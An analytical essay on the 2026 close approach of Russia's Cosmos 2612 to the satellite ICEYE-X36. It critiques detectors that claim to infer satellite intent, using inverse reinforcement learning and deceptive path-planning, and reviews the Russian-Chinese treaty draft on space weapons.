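Langbroek judged by eye that the manoeuvres were meant to bring the satellites together. Buitrago Montenegro tested this judgement by calculating where both satellites would have gone if neither had fired its engine. He used two-line element sets (TLEs), the short lists of numbers that describe each satellite's orbit in the public catalogue. The catalogue added three or four sets a day for each satellite. A standard model called SGP4 predicts a satellite's later positions from a single set, assuming the satellite does not manoeuvre.

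Such predictions have some error even for a satellite that never manoeuvres, so he first measured that error. He made predictions from element sets from the months before September, leaving out periods with a suspected manoeuvre, and compared them with later sets. He found that 95 per cent of predictions of one satellite's position relative to the other should be off by no more than 1.28 kilometres after one day, 6.23 after three days and 87.6 after ten.

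He then chose a cut-off some time before the closest approach, ignored everything published after it, and predicted both orbits forward without manoeuvres. If Δr is the position of Cosmos 2612 relative to X36, the discrepancy is

δ = |Δr(predicted) − Δr(observed)|.

He ruled out natural motion when δ was more than three times the expected error. In the 5,087 manoeuvre-free comparisons from the earlier months, δ was at most 2.25 times the expected error.

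The prediction with a cut-off early on 15 October, just before the final approach, put the two satellites 345 kilometres apart at the time they were actually closest, a discrepancy of 46 times the expected error. With a cut-off about a day later, the discrepancy was even larger, at 195 times the expected error. By then Cosmos 2612 was closing fast from behind. Without another manoeuvre it would have overtaken X36 and been 659 kilometres away by the morning of 18 October, so it had to brake to stay close. Predictions from the last day and a half before the closest approach matched what happened, but they also showed the satellites staying close for 75 to 95 hours, so leaving required a manoeuvre too.

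The last step removed one satellite's manoeuvres at a time from the prediction. Without Cosmos 2612's manoeuvres, the predicted position was wrong by 29 to 367 times the expected error at every cut-off where predictions from natural motion alone had failed. Without X36's, it was never wrong by more than 1.2 times the expected error, so X36 had done nothing detectable to bring the meeting about.

Buitrago Montenegro changed two of his three decision rules after the first run, and he reports both versions. Under the original rules, he found that the encounter required manoeuvres but could not attribute them to either satellite. One rule required the manoeuvres to bring the satellites closer at every cut-off, including cut-offs where the prediction error was too large for any result to pass. The other attributed the manoeuvres to whichever satellite his manoeuvre detector had flagged, but it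 had flagged both, even though the changes it detected in X36's orbit were tiny and no more frequent than usual. He limited the first rule to cut-offs where the prediction error was small enough for a result to pass, and he replaced the second with the one-at-a-time removal.

Changing the rules after seeing the result does little damage here. It is normally a reason for distrust, because a researcher can keep adjusting the rules until they give the wanted answer. But the rule that established the need for manoeuvres stayed the same, and the gap between 29 and 1.2 is so wide that almost any sensible rule would pick Cosmos 2612. The result also held for all 18 combinations of thresholds tested, though these were analyses of one encounter and not separate confirmations. The study has only two real comparison cases, both earlier passes by the same pair, so the method's false alarm rate across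 the whole catalogue is not yet known.

### Where 26 metres came from

Many news reports gave the closest distance as 26 metres. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) attributed the figure to tracking services including Orbital Radar, a website that automatically calculates close passes from public element sets. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* lists 26 metres for 16:07 UTC on 19 October, but according to Buitrago Montenegro's reconstruction, Cosmos 2612 had left the five-kilometre zone more than 32 hours earlier. The most likely explanation is that the website was using element sets from before the retreat, which would have predicted that the satellites stayed together. The page also lists 136 metres, 578 metres and 7.82 kilometres for the pair, and includes a warning that element sets are uncertain on the scale of kilometres.

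Langbroek put the distance between the satellites at 26 to 470 metres at 01:35 on 18 October, according to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026). Buitrago Montenegro calculated a distance of 39 metres at 06:33 that morning, but he did not treat this as a measurement because the method's uncertainty at that moment was 750 metres. He could conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the satellites were less than 790 metres apart. The true distance may have been 26 metres, but the public data fit 500 metres equally well.

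Novelly (2026), in *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite*, published a picture that the imaging company Vantor took from space on 17 October, with an estimated distance of 1.02 kilometres. LeoLabs, which tracks objects in orbit, put the closest distance at about a third of a mile, or some 500 metres. Both 26 metres and 500 metres are close enough to take photographs or jam a radio, but the difference matters for a satellite with a robotic arm. The public data cannot show whether Cosmos 2612 ever came close enough to use one.

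Claims that the encounter was the first of its kind also need qualifying. Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* reported McDowell's view that it "may be" the first unapproved rendezvous in low Earth orbit. Feshchuk (2026), in *Запад обеспокоен маневрами российского военного спутника "Космос-2612"*, a report on the Russian state news site Vesti, dropped the "may be" but still limited the claim to working satellites in low orbit. Bart Hendrickx, who researches Russia's space programme, told Meduza that he knew of no closer encounter in low orbit.

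None of this applies to the geostationary ring, where American and Russian satellites have been stopping near other countries' satellites for years. It also covers only what outsiders can see, so it leaves out missions such as the American XSS-11.

### Consent and contact

Langbroek called the approach "completely non-consensual", and Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* used the same description. They are almost certainly right, but tracking alone doesn't establish it. As Buitrago Montenegro points out, an approach with the owner's permission would have looked the same. X36 did not move away, which might mean that its operator agreed, had not noticed or had no fuel to spare. The evidence against consent is that a company under contract to Ukraine's defence ministry had no evident reason to invite a Russian military satellite to within a kilometre,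 and that the US government complained about the approach.

A spokesperson for ICEYE's American arm told David (2026), in *Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite*, that the company was tracking the situation closely and had designed its constellation for "continuity and resilience". This is reassuring about the constellation as a whole but leaves open whether anything happened to X36. The orbital data show no sign of a collision or a push, but they would not reveal jamming or laser damage. While the two satellites were still close together, Langbroek wrote that if X36 stopped working that night, it would be very suspicious but hard to attribute to Cosmos 2612.

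### The exchange at the UN

The United States made its accusation public on 21 October, during a debate at the United Nations (Radio Slobodna Evropa, *SAD optužuju Rusiju za 'namerno nepromišljen' potez s prolaskom vojnog satelita*). American officials called the move "deliberately reckless" (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*). They also spoke of "threatening behavior" and orbital "weapons operations" (Wilkins, 2026, *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"*).

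Public tracking supports the word "deliberately" in these charges and makes "reckless" a fair opinion, since an error at that distance could have wrecked both satellites. The charge of "weapons operations" concerns what Cosmos 2612 carried or was practising, and a sceptic would need other evidence to accept it. The Pentagon declined to give Novelly details of the Russian manoeuvres.

On the same day, Russia's Foreign Ministry proposed that UN members accept legal obligations not to place weapons of any kind in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). Such an obligation would not have settled the argument over Cosmos 2612, because both sides would still have had to agree on whether it was a weapon. Washington had also weakened its own position by admitting that it had deployed weapons in orbit. Moscow had criticized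 that admission five weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026).

Yuri Knutov, a commentator rather than an official, defended the approach in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In *Орбитальный контроль* (2026), he called Cosmos 2612 an inspector and said that the approach broke no international law. He argued that states are supposed to register each satellite and its purpose with the UN, but that in practice intelligence satellites often pass as civilian ones. Six weeks later, Moscow decided to stop reporting its own military satellites to the UN, as Gohd (2026) described in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*.

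### Five readings of the visit

The track fits Knutov's explanation that the approach was an inspection. Juliana Suess had already doubted this motive in *Checkmate?*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, written between the May plane match and the October approach. She argued that X36 is a commercial product whose resolution and capabilities are public. An intelligence service might still want to see antennas that the public material does not describe. But Vantor photographed X36 without any long pursuit, while Cosmos 2612 stayed for 41 hours. The same article in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* also promised that Russia would prevent the use of Western commercial satellites for reconnaissance, which goes well beyond inspecting them.

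Suess thought that radio interference or interception was the most likely motive. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that 38 per cent of ICEYE's data contributed directly to strikes, so Russia would gain from reading the data or cutting them off. Both jamming and interception are easier at close range. A jammer half a kilometre from its target delivers ten thousand times as much power as the same jammer at fifty kilometres. A ground dish's beam that is a hundred kilometres wide at geostationary height is only about a kilometre and a half wide at X36's height, so a satellite has to fly almost alongside X36 to overhear commands sent up to it. The approach could therefore have been useful to Russia, but this is not evidence that any jamming or interception took place.

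Four new satellites had used a great deal of their fuel to reach X36's orbital plane, which shortened the time they could work. Suess argued that Russia was unlikely to use so much fuel merely to intimidate someone, particularly with its space industry in poor shape.

Her argument rules out a casual gesture, but it is less useful for choosing between motives, because an inspector, a jammer and a weapon would all have needed the same change of plane. Nor does anyone outside Russia know how much fuel these satellites carry. By October, Cosmos 2612 had already made most of the total velocity change, including the roughly two-thirds needed to match planes. Once it had parked behind X36, a frightening visit took little fuel, with the final approach, the stay and the retreat requiring about six metres per second in total.

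*Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) quotes the view that Russia was "demonstrating military prowess in a manner that the Ukrainians cannot respond to". The choice of target supports this view. A senior Russian official had warned in 2022 that commercial satellites could become legitimate targets for retaliation, and Moscow must have known that amateurs would see the approach in the public catalogue. Suess accepted intimidation as a secondary aim, but part of her argument for it is wrong. She mistook X36 for the "People's Satellite" that Ukrainians raised money for in 2022, but X36 was not launched until March 2024.

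The visit may also have been a rehearsal, since it gave Russian controllers practice in reaching a satellite without its operator's help. But they could have had most of that practice with one of the five satellites from the same launch, without causing a dispute at the UN. So rehearsal explains the skill of the approach better than it explains the choice of X36.

That leaves preparation for an attack. On the evening of 17 October, Langbroek wondered whether he was watching the first real attack by one satellite on another. Cosmos 2612 left the next morning, and nobody has reported any damage. This is strong evidence against a plan to strike that night, but hardly any evidence against a plan to be able to strike later. Langbroek said at the time that the departure could be a retreat or the first step towards a new approach. On 27 October, Cosmos 2612 was still in X36's orbital plane, 494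 kilometres behind it and only slightly farther back than where it had set out twelve days before. It could have returned within days, using enough fuel to change its speed by a few metres per second.

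## Can intent be inferred from how a satellite moves?

Public tracking showed that Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred deliberately to reach ICEYE-X36, but at least five motives fit the track, and analysts had to weigh them by hand. Since nobody can watch every pair of satellites, several research groups want software to do part of that work, and some call the result a measure of intent. The programme of the AMOS Conference (2022), a space surveillance meeting in Hawaii, already listed a talk by Thomas Kelecy of the Stratagem Group titled "Predicted Intent Inferred from Real-time Rendezvous and Proximity Behavior".

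Software has to detect a manoeuvre before it can judge the manoeuvre's purpose. Engineers are getting good at detection, at least in simulation. Han, Choi and Kong (2026), in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*, simulated four sensors in orbit that measured the direction of a geostationary satellite once a minute. Their method detected velocity changes of 1 to 3 metres per second and kept false declarations below 5 per cent. Zhou, Armellin and colleagues (2025), in *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator*, reached up to 99.33 per cent accuracy for simulated spacecraft between the Earth and the Moon. But most manoeuvres are routine. A geostationary satellite typically corrects its position every week or two, so detecting an engine firing tells an observer very little about its purpose.

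### Scoring satellites in pairs

A satellite that stalks another can look ordinary when software analyses it alone, and its target may do nothing. *PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) therefore presents a detector that scores two satellites together, using only the public catalogue of orbital elements. The score is meant to estimate the probability that one satellite is making an "adversarial" approach to the other. The paper defines this as staying close to a satellite that the approaching operator does not own, to eavesdrop or send a political message.

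1. *Positions.* The software works out where both satellites were at every hour of a 14-day window, which gives 336 moments.
2. *Relative motion.* For each moment it calculates how fast the gap is opening or closing, the relative speed, and the angle between the two orbital planes. It ignores the distance itself, because an adversary can choose its distance and some harmless pairs fly closer together than most inspectors do.
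3. *Reconstruction.* A neural network tries to reproduce the sequence of those three numbers, using other moments in the window as a guide.
4. *Score.* The larger the network's errors, the more unusual the pair, and the higher the score.

The novelty is in the third step. Networks of this type usually start from the expectation that moments close together in time belong together. PairWatch also links moments with similar relative motion, even if they are days apart. For moments t and t′, the expected link is proportional to

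exp(−(t − t′)²/σ² − α‖g(t) − g(t′)‖²/β²),

where g contains the three numbers from the second step and their absolute values, and the network learns σ, α and β. The absolute values are there because an approach and a retreat are mirror images. Without them, a gap that closes at five kilometres per second would look very different from one that opens at the same speed.

Kwon and Yoon tested this on a benchmark of 359 time windows. Eleven contain real close approaches by Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020, and another 100 contain simulated approaches. The rest are harmless: neighbouring Starlink satellites, research satellites flying in formation, and routine position-keeping. They measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen approach scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless window, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect.

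A standard detector that looks at one satellite at a time scored 0.228 on the real approaches, well below random guessing. PairWatch scored a perfect 1 against routine traffic, ranking all 11 real approaches above all 82 routine windows in the test set, though the gap between the lowest-scoring approach and the highest-scoring routine window was only 0.010. None of the eight rival methods separated the two groups completely.

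This is a good result on a small sample, but Kwon and Yoon claim too much from it. They redrew the sample at random 1,000 times and found that the separation held every time, which they take as proof that it is not an accident of small numbers. The separation had to hold, because each redraw only repeats or omits windows from the original sample, and if every approach outscores every routine window there, the same is true of any selection from it.

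Kwon and Yoon found no false alarms in 82 windows, which is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. The true rate could be higher still, because this calculation treats the windows as independent and because Kwon and Yoon could set the threshold after seeing the scores. They envisage scanning 60,000 pairs at a time with no false alarms, but on their evidence a scan could produce anything from none to more than 2,000.

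### The friendly formation

The German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X fly together to map the height of the Earth's surface. They circle each other in a helix, typically about two kilometres apart but at times only 120 metres. When Kwon and Yoon compared the 11 real approaches with this formation, PairWatch scored 0.60, close to guesswork, and no other method did noticeably better. PairWatch detects a gap that closes and opens symmetrically twice per orbit, and both the helix and a deliberate inspection produce this pattern. Kwon and Yoon accept that only the mission's purpose would separate the two at this resolution, and that purpose is "absent from the kinematic stream".

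They also ran the trained detector on Shijian-21's approach to the dead Chinese navigation satellite that it towed away. The approach scored higher than all the routine windows and the median Russian approach. They present this as evidence that a detector tuned to Russian satellites in low orbit also works on a Chinese one in the geostationary ring. It does work as a detector of close visits, but China owned both satellites, so the visit was not adversarial under the paper's own definition and the high score was a false alarm.

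The 11 Russian cases may have the same problem. Kwon and Yoon introduce the subject with the shadowing of the American satellite USA 245, but their real data come from the US public catalogue, which omits that satellite's orbit. They describe the 11 events as close approaches "between Russian inspector satellites". If that description is literally true, Russia owned both satellites each time, and the benchmark contains no real example of what the detector is supposed to find.

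Ownership can't be inferred from how satellites move, and looking it up would not reliably separate benign from hostile approaches. It would easily clear TanDEM-X and Shijian-21, but not the American servicing satellite MEV-1, which docked with a communications satellite belonging to another company, Intelsat, at Intelsat's request. It would also clear any country that rehearsed an attack on its own satellites, as the Soviet Union did.

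Simulated data can also inflate a model's score. LSTM-AD, an older neural network, had the best overall score on the benchmark, 0.957 against 0.885 for PairWatch. Its lead came from a single comparison, between simulated approaches and formation flying, where it scored 0.98. When real approaches replaced the simulated ones, it fell to 0.60 like the others. Kwon and Yoon concluded that it had learned to recognise simulator output.

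Simulations can also define intent in advance by assigning certain behaviours to each label. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features* (2025) describes a classifier for threats to a geostationary communications satellite. In its simulated training data, "benign" satellites keep their distance and cause little radio interference, while "threatening" ones approach aggressively and keep interfering. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would recognise aggressive approaches and jamming. Jamming is already harmful, so detecting it doesn't require inferring intent. The simulation also includes no friendly satellites that come close for a good reason.

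### Feasible harm under the name of intent

*Hostile Intent Probability Engine* (Christopherson, Kardas and colleagues, 2026) tries to directly estimate the probability that a foreign satellite is hostile. The engine is a student project from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, and US Space Command hosts the report on its website. The engine considers four kinds of harm: collision, grappling, jamming and directed energy, such as a laser.

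The engine predicts the orbits of a suspect satellite and a protected one, on the assumption that neither manoeuvres, and finds the time and distance of their closest approach. Since nobody knows either position exactly, it then draws a large number of possible separations, d, scattered around the predicted one. For each kind of harm, it counts how often the suspect would be within range. For grappling,

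P(grappling) = (draws in which d ≤ length of the robotic arm) / (all draws).

The other three calculations have the same form, each with a different range. The engine combines the four probabilities into a single "hostility score", using weights that the operator can adjust.

This calculation uses only distance and equipment. A servicing satellite with a robotic arm would get the same grappling probability whether it was beside a paying customer or a victim. The report's glossary accurately defines the probability of grappling as the chance that the target is within the arm's reach. The word "intent" appears only when the engine adds the four results together.

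The probabilities can also be misleading about feasibility. The students assume an initial uncertainty of one kilometre in each direction for each satellite. If a suspect with a two-metre arm were touching its target, this uncertainty would place fewer than one draw in a billion within the arm's reach, so the engine would calculate a near-zero chance of grappling. By contrast, a satellite with a jammer that works at up to 100 kilometres would get a jamming probability of almost 1 for passing by at 50 kilometres, whatever its purpose.

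According to the report, the engine met its target of at least 80 per cent precision in inferring intent. The team generated the test cases itself, so this figure measures agreement with its own scenarios, and the report recommends further testing with real data. The report also mentions clues that would indicate a satellite's purpose more directly, such as repeated close approaches, but the appendices that describe the algorithms do not define these clues.

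Operators need to know which satellites could do harm, but the student project's "hostile intent" label is dangerous. An officer who saw a hostile-intent score of 0.9 could easily believe that the satellite had met Azcárate Ortega's test for anticipatory force, a reasonable probability of harm, when the engine had calculated only that the satellite was in range.

### How quickly could it attack?

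He, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory*, looked at what a manoeuvre achieves. Whenever the catalogue publishes new orbital elements for a suspect satellite, their software calculates the shortest flight that would bring it into collision with its target, for any departure during the next day. It assumes that the suspect can change its velocity by up to 500 metres per second. The software does this twice, once from the new elements and once from the old ones, as if the satellite had never manoeuvred. The score is

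intent = T(old) / (T(old) + T(new)),

where T is the shortest flight time. A score of 0.5 means that nothing has changed, and a score near 1 means that the latest manoeuvre has made a much faster attack possible. The comparison with a satellite that never manoeuvred resembles Buitrago Montenegro's reconstruction of the Cosmos 2612 encounter.

To validate the score, He and colleagues used the first flight of Japan's HTV cargo ship to the International Space Station, in September 2009, which has a published list of manoeuvres. As the ship closed in, the shortest possible attack time fell from 22 minutes to 1, giving a score of 22/23, or 0.96. They then calculated a peak score of 0.91 for the Russian satellites Cosmos 2542 and 2543 near USA 245, and a score of about 0.8 for Shijian-25's approach to Shijian-21.

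The highest score of the three therefore belongs to a cargo ship that the station's crew was waiting to catch with a robotic arm. He and colleagues count this as a success because the software detected the known manoeuvres. The score does detect when one satellite has improved its access to another, and it can pick up changes that hardly affect the distance between them. But He and colleagues write that scores near 1 indicate "a high likelihood of hostile maneuvers", and their own test case contradicts this.

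The score can also jump at short range. Earlier in the same flight, it rose to 0.67 although the ship had made no documented manoeuvre since the previous reading. Between the two readings, the duration of the shortest possible attack had fallen from two minutes to one.

The paper's model of the contest between the two operators is more useful than the score. In this model, the suspect satellite has no hostile purpose until its government decides on war. Its controllers learn of the decision, but the defender never does and has to infer it from what the satellite does next. The defender can raise an alert, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, but evasion uses fuel, so the total time on alert is limited. The defender also has to commit to a rule for raising alerts, and the attacker is assumed to know that rule.

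He and colleagues point out that the attacker should then behave in almost the same way before and after the decision. The attacker can also make alarming but harmless moves early on, so that the defender uses up its alerts. They leave the full solution of the game to future work, but the set-up already limits what any detector can do, because there is no hostile plan to detect before the decision. If the satellite is already in position when the order arrives, the defender may see no further manoeuvre until the attack.

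Other researchers have tried adding evidence beyond the orbit itself. *Developments for the Characterization of Spacecraft Proximity Operations*, from Virginia Tech, combines relative motion with the spacecraft's characteristics and the conditions around it in a Bayesian network, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. In *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs*, Weeden proposes sorting close approaches in the geostationary ring by whether the two satellites cooperate. Calling an approach noncooperative is a weaker claim than calling it hostile, and the owner of the approached satellite can usually say whether it is correct.

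### What an alarm is worth

Even a detector that did respond to hostility could raise mostly false alarms, because hostile approaches are rare. Suppose a monitoring centre scores 10,000 pairs of satellites, 5 of which involve a hostile approach. Its detector catches all 5 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or about 100. Only 5 of the roughly 105 alarms, or about 5 per cent, are real.

In general, if h is the share of pairs that are hostile, s the share of hostile pairs that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless pairs that it flags, then

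P(hostile, given an alarm) = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f).

The 5 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true number, but it is probably small. Buitrago Montenegro cites an earlier search of orbital data for satellites that shared a plane and stayed close together. That search found only a few unexplained cases between satellites of different countries.

For half the alarms in this example to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about 5 of the 9,995 harmless pairs, or 0.05 per cent. To show such a low rate with 95 per cent confidence, its developers would need to run it on about 6,000 independent harmless windows without a false alarm, whereas Kwon and Yoon had 82.

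Reducing 10,000 pairs to 105 is still useful if people then examine each one. They can look up the owners, telephone the operator or observe the satellites with a telescope. But if a government treats an alarm as proof, or connects it to an automatic response, about 95 per cent of the responses would be directed at satellites that had done nothing wrong.

Running a second detector on the flagged pairs helps much more if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. Detectors that work from the same motion tend to make the same mistakes, and every method that Kwon and Yoon tested had trouble with TanDEM-X. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent, a second detector that also had a 1 per cent false alarm rate would leave about one harmless pair alongside the five hostile ones.

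### Many goals fit the same conduct

Better data or a larger network would not fully resolve this confusion. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the underlying problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a numerical reward to each situation, and software searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Ng and Russell studied how to do the reverse and infer the reward by watching an agent that already behaves optimally.

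Suppose that an agent chooses the same action in every situation. (This loses no generality, since one can relabel the actions.) Let P* be the matrix of probabilities that this action leads from each situation to each other one, and Pₐ the matrix for some alternative action a. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later, and let I be the identity matrix. Ng and Russell proved that the observed behaviour is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when

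(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative a.

The term (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the total future reward the agent can expect from each situation if it keeps taking its usual actions. So the condition requires that the agent never gains by taking a different action for one step.

Many different rewards satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because no change in behaviour could then earn the agent more. If two lists of rewards satisfy the condition, so does their sum. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that are small and that heavily penalise any departure from the observed behaviour. These preferences are a sensible way to break ties, but they aren't evidence about what the agent wants.

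One operator might park a satellite beside another to photograph it, while a second might do so to be able to disable it within an hour of receiving an order. Both do best by matching the target's orbital plane, closing in and staying there. They would act differently only once the order came, so until then an observer can't tell from the satellites' movements which goal each operator has.

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treated an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into conduct. An observer sees only the conduct and has to infer both parts from it. Any conduct could come from an agent that perfectly pursues a reward for behaving that way, from one that has the opposite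 reward and always makes the worst possible choice, or from one that has no goal and acts by reflex.

When too many explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here, because those three absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Each needs only a description of the conduct and a few extra instructions. A believable account of a person's aims and mistakes is likely to be more complicated.

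DART's track when it collided with MUBLCOM in 2005 fits both a failed friendly rendezvous and a successful attack. Investigators could tell which it was because they had the spacecraft's own data and knew what NASA had asked it to do. A foreign observer with only the track would have had to judge intent by assuming how often NASA makes mistakes.

People can still infer motives, as they do every day, but they rely on assumptions from outside the conduct they observe. The RUSI essay's argument that Russia would not use so much fuel merely to intimidate someone depends on the assumption that Russian planners weigh fuel use against the benefits. This is plausible, but tracking data could not confirm it.

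A satellite's motion can still rule out some goals. A satellite that never enters a ground station's beam is probably not there to overhear the station. An attacker that must touch its target poses no immediate danger from 50 kilometres away. Harmful goals are much harder to rule out when a satellite is close to its target, since a weapon can make the same manoeuvres as an inspection satellite and also photograph the target.

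An observer can learn more about an agent's intent by watching it under different conditions. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an observer who can redesign the agent's surroundings at will can recover its reward as fully as theory permits in a small number of experiments. The observer must control the agent's surroundings, and the agent must not change its behaviour because it is being studied. Governments cannot meet either condition in orbit. They can move the target satellite to see whether a visitor follows, but this uses up fuel and the result is ambiguous.

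### Hiding a goal and exposing it

*Recognizing Deception in Trajectories* makes the case for studying movement: when nobody can question a suspect, movement may be the only behaviour that separates friend from enemy. Unfortunately, the suspect can plan its movements with an observer in mind. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina worked out how in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017). They started from a common method for guessing where a traveller is heading, which is to ask how much of a detour the route so far would be for each possible destination. For a traveller who started at s and is now at n, the detour for destination g is

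cost(s to n) + cost(n to g) − cost(s to g).

An observer can judge how likely a destination is by how much of a detour the path so far would be on the way there. The smaller the detour, the more likely the destination. A deceiver can exploit this by heading for a false destination first, or by choosing a route that suits the false destination and the real one about equally well. Either way, deception eventually stops being possible because the real destination becomes the most likely one, and a good deceptive route delays that point as long as possible.

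In the geostationary ring, an attacker may not need a special route to hide its intent. For example, a servicing satellite might drift east towards a customer ten degrees away and pass a foreign satellite at six degrees. For the first six degrees, it is on a direct route to both, so its path doesn't show an observer which one it is heading for. The first useful sign is the engine firing that stops the drift, and by then the satellite has nearly arrived. In low orbit, deception can be harder because approaching a false target in a different orbital plane would take a great deal of fuel.

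Defenders can instead try to change the setting, an idea that Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced in *Goal Recognition Design* (2014). They measured a setting by its "worst-case distinctiveness", the greatest number of steps an agent can take along an efficient route before its destination becomes clear. Suppose an airport has two groups of gates, and passengers for both walk the same first sixty metres of a hall. A barrier down the middle would make them choose a side at the entrance, without making anyone walk further. Keren, Gal and Karpas wrote algorithms that search for such changes without lengthening the best route to any goal.

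The approach corridor to the International Space Station exists for safety, but it also makes a visiting spacecraft that strays from it stand out while there is still time to react. Keep-out zones around other satellites could provide some of the same warning.

The method distinguishes goals that lead to different places, but an inspector and a weapon may both be heading for a point half a kilometre from the same satellite. In that case, the worst-case distinctiveness, which is the farthest a satellite can travel before its path reveals its goal, is the entire approach, and no barrier along the way can reduce it. A rule would help only if the inspection could be done from somewhere the attack could not.

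How a satellite moves can sometimes help distinguish honest inspection from an attack. A camera can take useful pictures during a brief pass, so a rule against long stays would hinder honest inspectors fairly little, and a 41-hour stay would need explaining. Such a rule wouldn't work for refuelling and towing, because the servicer has to take hold of its client. The clearest difference between an honest servicer and an attacker would then be whether the client's owner had agreed to the visit.

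## Would inspecting the spacecraft settle the question?

A telescope on the ground shows where a spacecraft goes, but little of what it carries. An inspector who examined it before launch, or photographed it at close range in orbit, could see whether it had a robotic arm, a laser or an explosive charge. A treaty banning all space weapons would depend on such evidence to tell banned spacecraft from permitted ones. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but governments have never agreed to ban other space weapons.

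### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China proposed such a ban in 2008, when they took their draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space (PPWT) to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiate arms treaties. Their revised text is in the Conference's *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014). States that joined would promise not to place weapons in outer space, and not to use or threaten force against each other's space objects.

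The draft uses the disputed definition of a space weapon as an object "produced or converted" to do harm. The target can be in space, in the air or on the ground, and a single component can count as a weapon. (The 2008 version said "specially produced or converted" and did not mention components.) An interceptor packed with explosives would fall under the ban, but a servicing satellite's robotic arm probably would not, whatever its current owner plans to do with it.

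The definition of a weapon may also be too broad. A debris harpoon is built to pierce satellites, and a spacecraft that drags a dead rocket stage down to burn up in the atmosphere is built to destroy an object in space. The draft exempts operations to stop "uncontrolled flight" at the request of the state responsible for the object, but this exemption is in the definition of force, not the definition of a weapon. Read literally, the text would ban a harpoon meant for removing debris more easily than a robotic arm meant for attack.

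The 2014 revision also narrowed the definition of force. The 2008 version included temporarily disrupting a satellite or deliberately changing its orbit. The revision defines force as "any action intended to inflict damage" on another state's space object, so towing a working satellite out of position without damaging it may no longer count. A threat of force now requires a "clear expression" of the intention to do damage. Cosmos 2612 spent 41 hours beside ICEYE-X36 without any such announcement, so Russia could have argued that this was not a threat of force under its own treaty.

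### Objections and replies

The United States answered the first draft in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative* (2008). It objected that the ban left out ground-based weapons that can attack satellites, including missiles, lasers and jammers. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile in January 2007, and the United States read the treaty as allowing such a test. States could also build and store orbital weapons on the ground and launch them in a crisis, which arms-control specialists call breakout. The draft also offered no binding verification, only the possibility of a later protocol. The United States added that Russian officials had conceded in informal talks in 2007 that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was unrealistic.

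According to a United Nations summary of a 2007 debate, an American delegate argued that nobody could verify a treaty on satellites because any object in orbit could be a weapon if someone deliberately put it on a collision course. The same reasoning would rule out a treaty on chemical weapons, since many chemical plants could make poison. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors into factories. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owners intend them for a permitted purpose and hold them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspectors can therefore check the types and quantities, and a treaty on satellites would need something equivalent to measure.

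The United States also said in its letter to the Conference on Disarmament that limits on space systems beyond the existing treaties would not serve its national security, so it would probably have rejected even a perfectly verifiable draft. It described opposition to such limits as consistent policy for thirty years, which is hard to reconcile with American negotiators' 1979 proposal to ban damage to satellites.

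Russia and China revised the procedures in their draft treaty on weapons in space to meet US objections. The first draft let a simple majority amend the treaty and gave a new executive body the power to "take steps to put an end to the violation", both of which the United States called unacceptable. The 2014 draft requires consensus for amendments and limits the body to establishing violations, making recommendations and referring disputes to the UN. *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* (2014), from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, noted changes to every article but, at first glance, no new elements. The ban still did not cover weapons on the ground. A critic in The Space Review took China's disguised anti-satellite tests as a sign that China never meant to include such weapons.

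The text still left verification to a possible later protocol. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the sponsors answered other governments' comments in a working paper and want discussions that would improve the text. Supporters can point to treaties that began without inspectors, such as the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention is weak support for their case, because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

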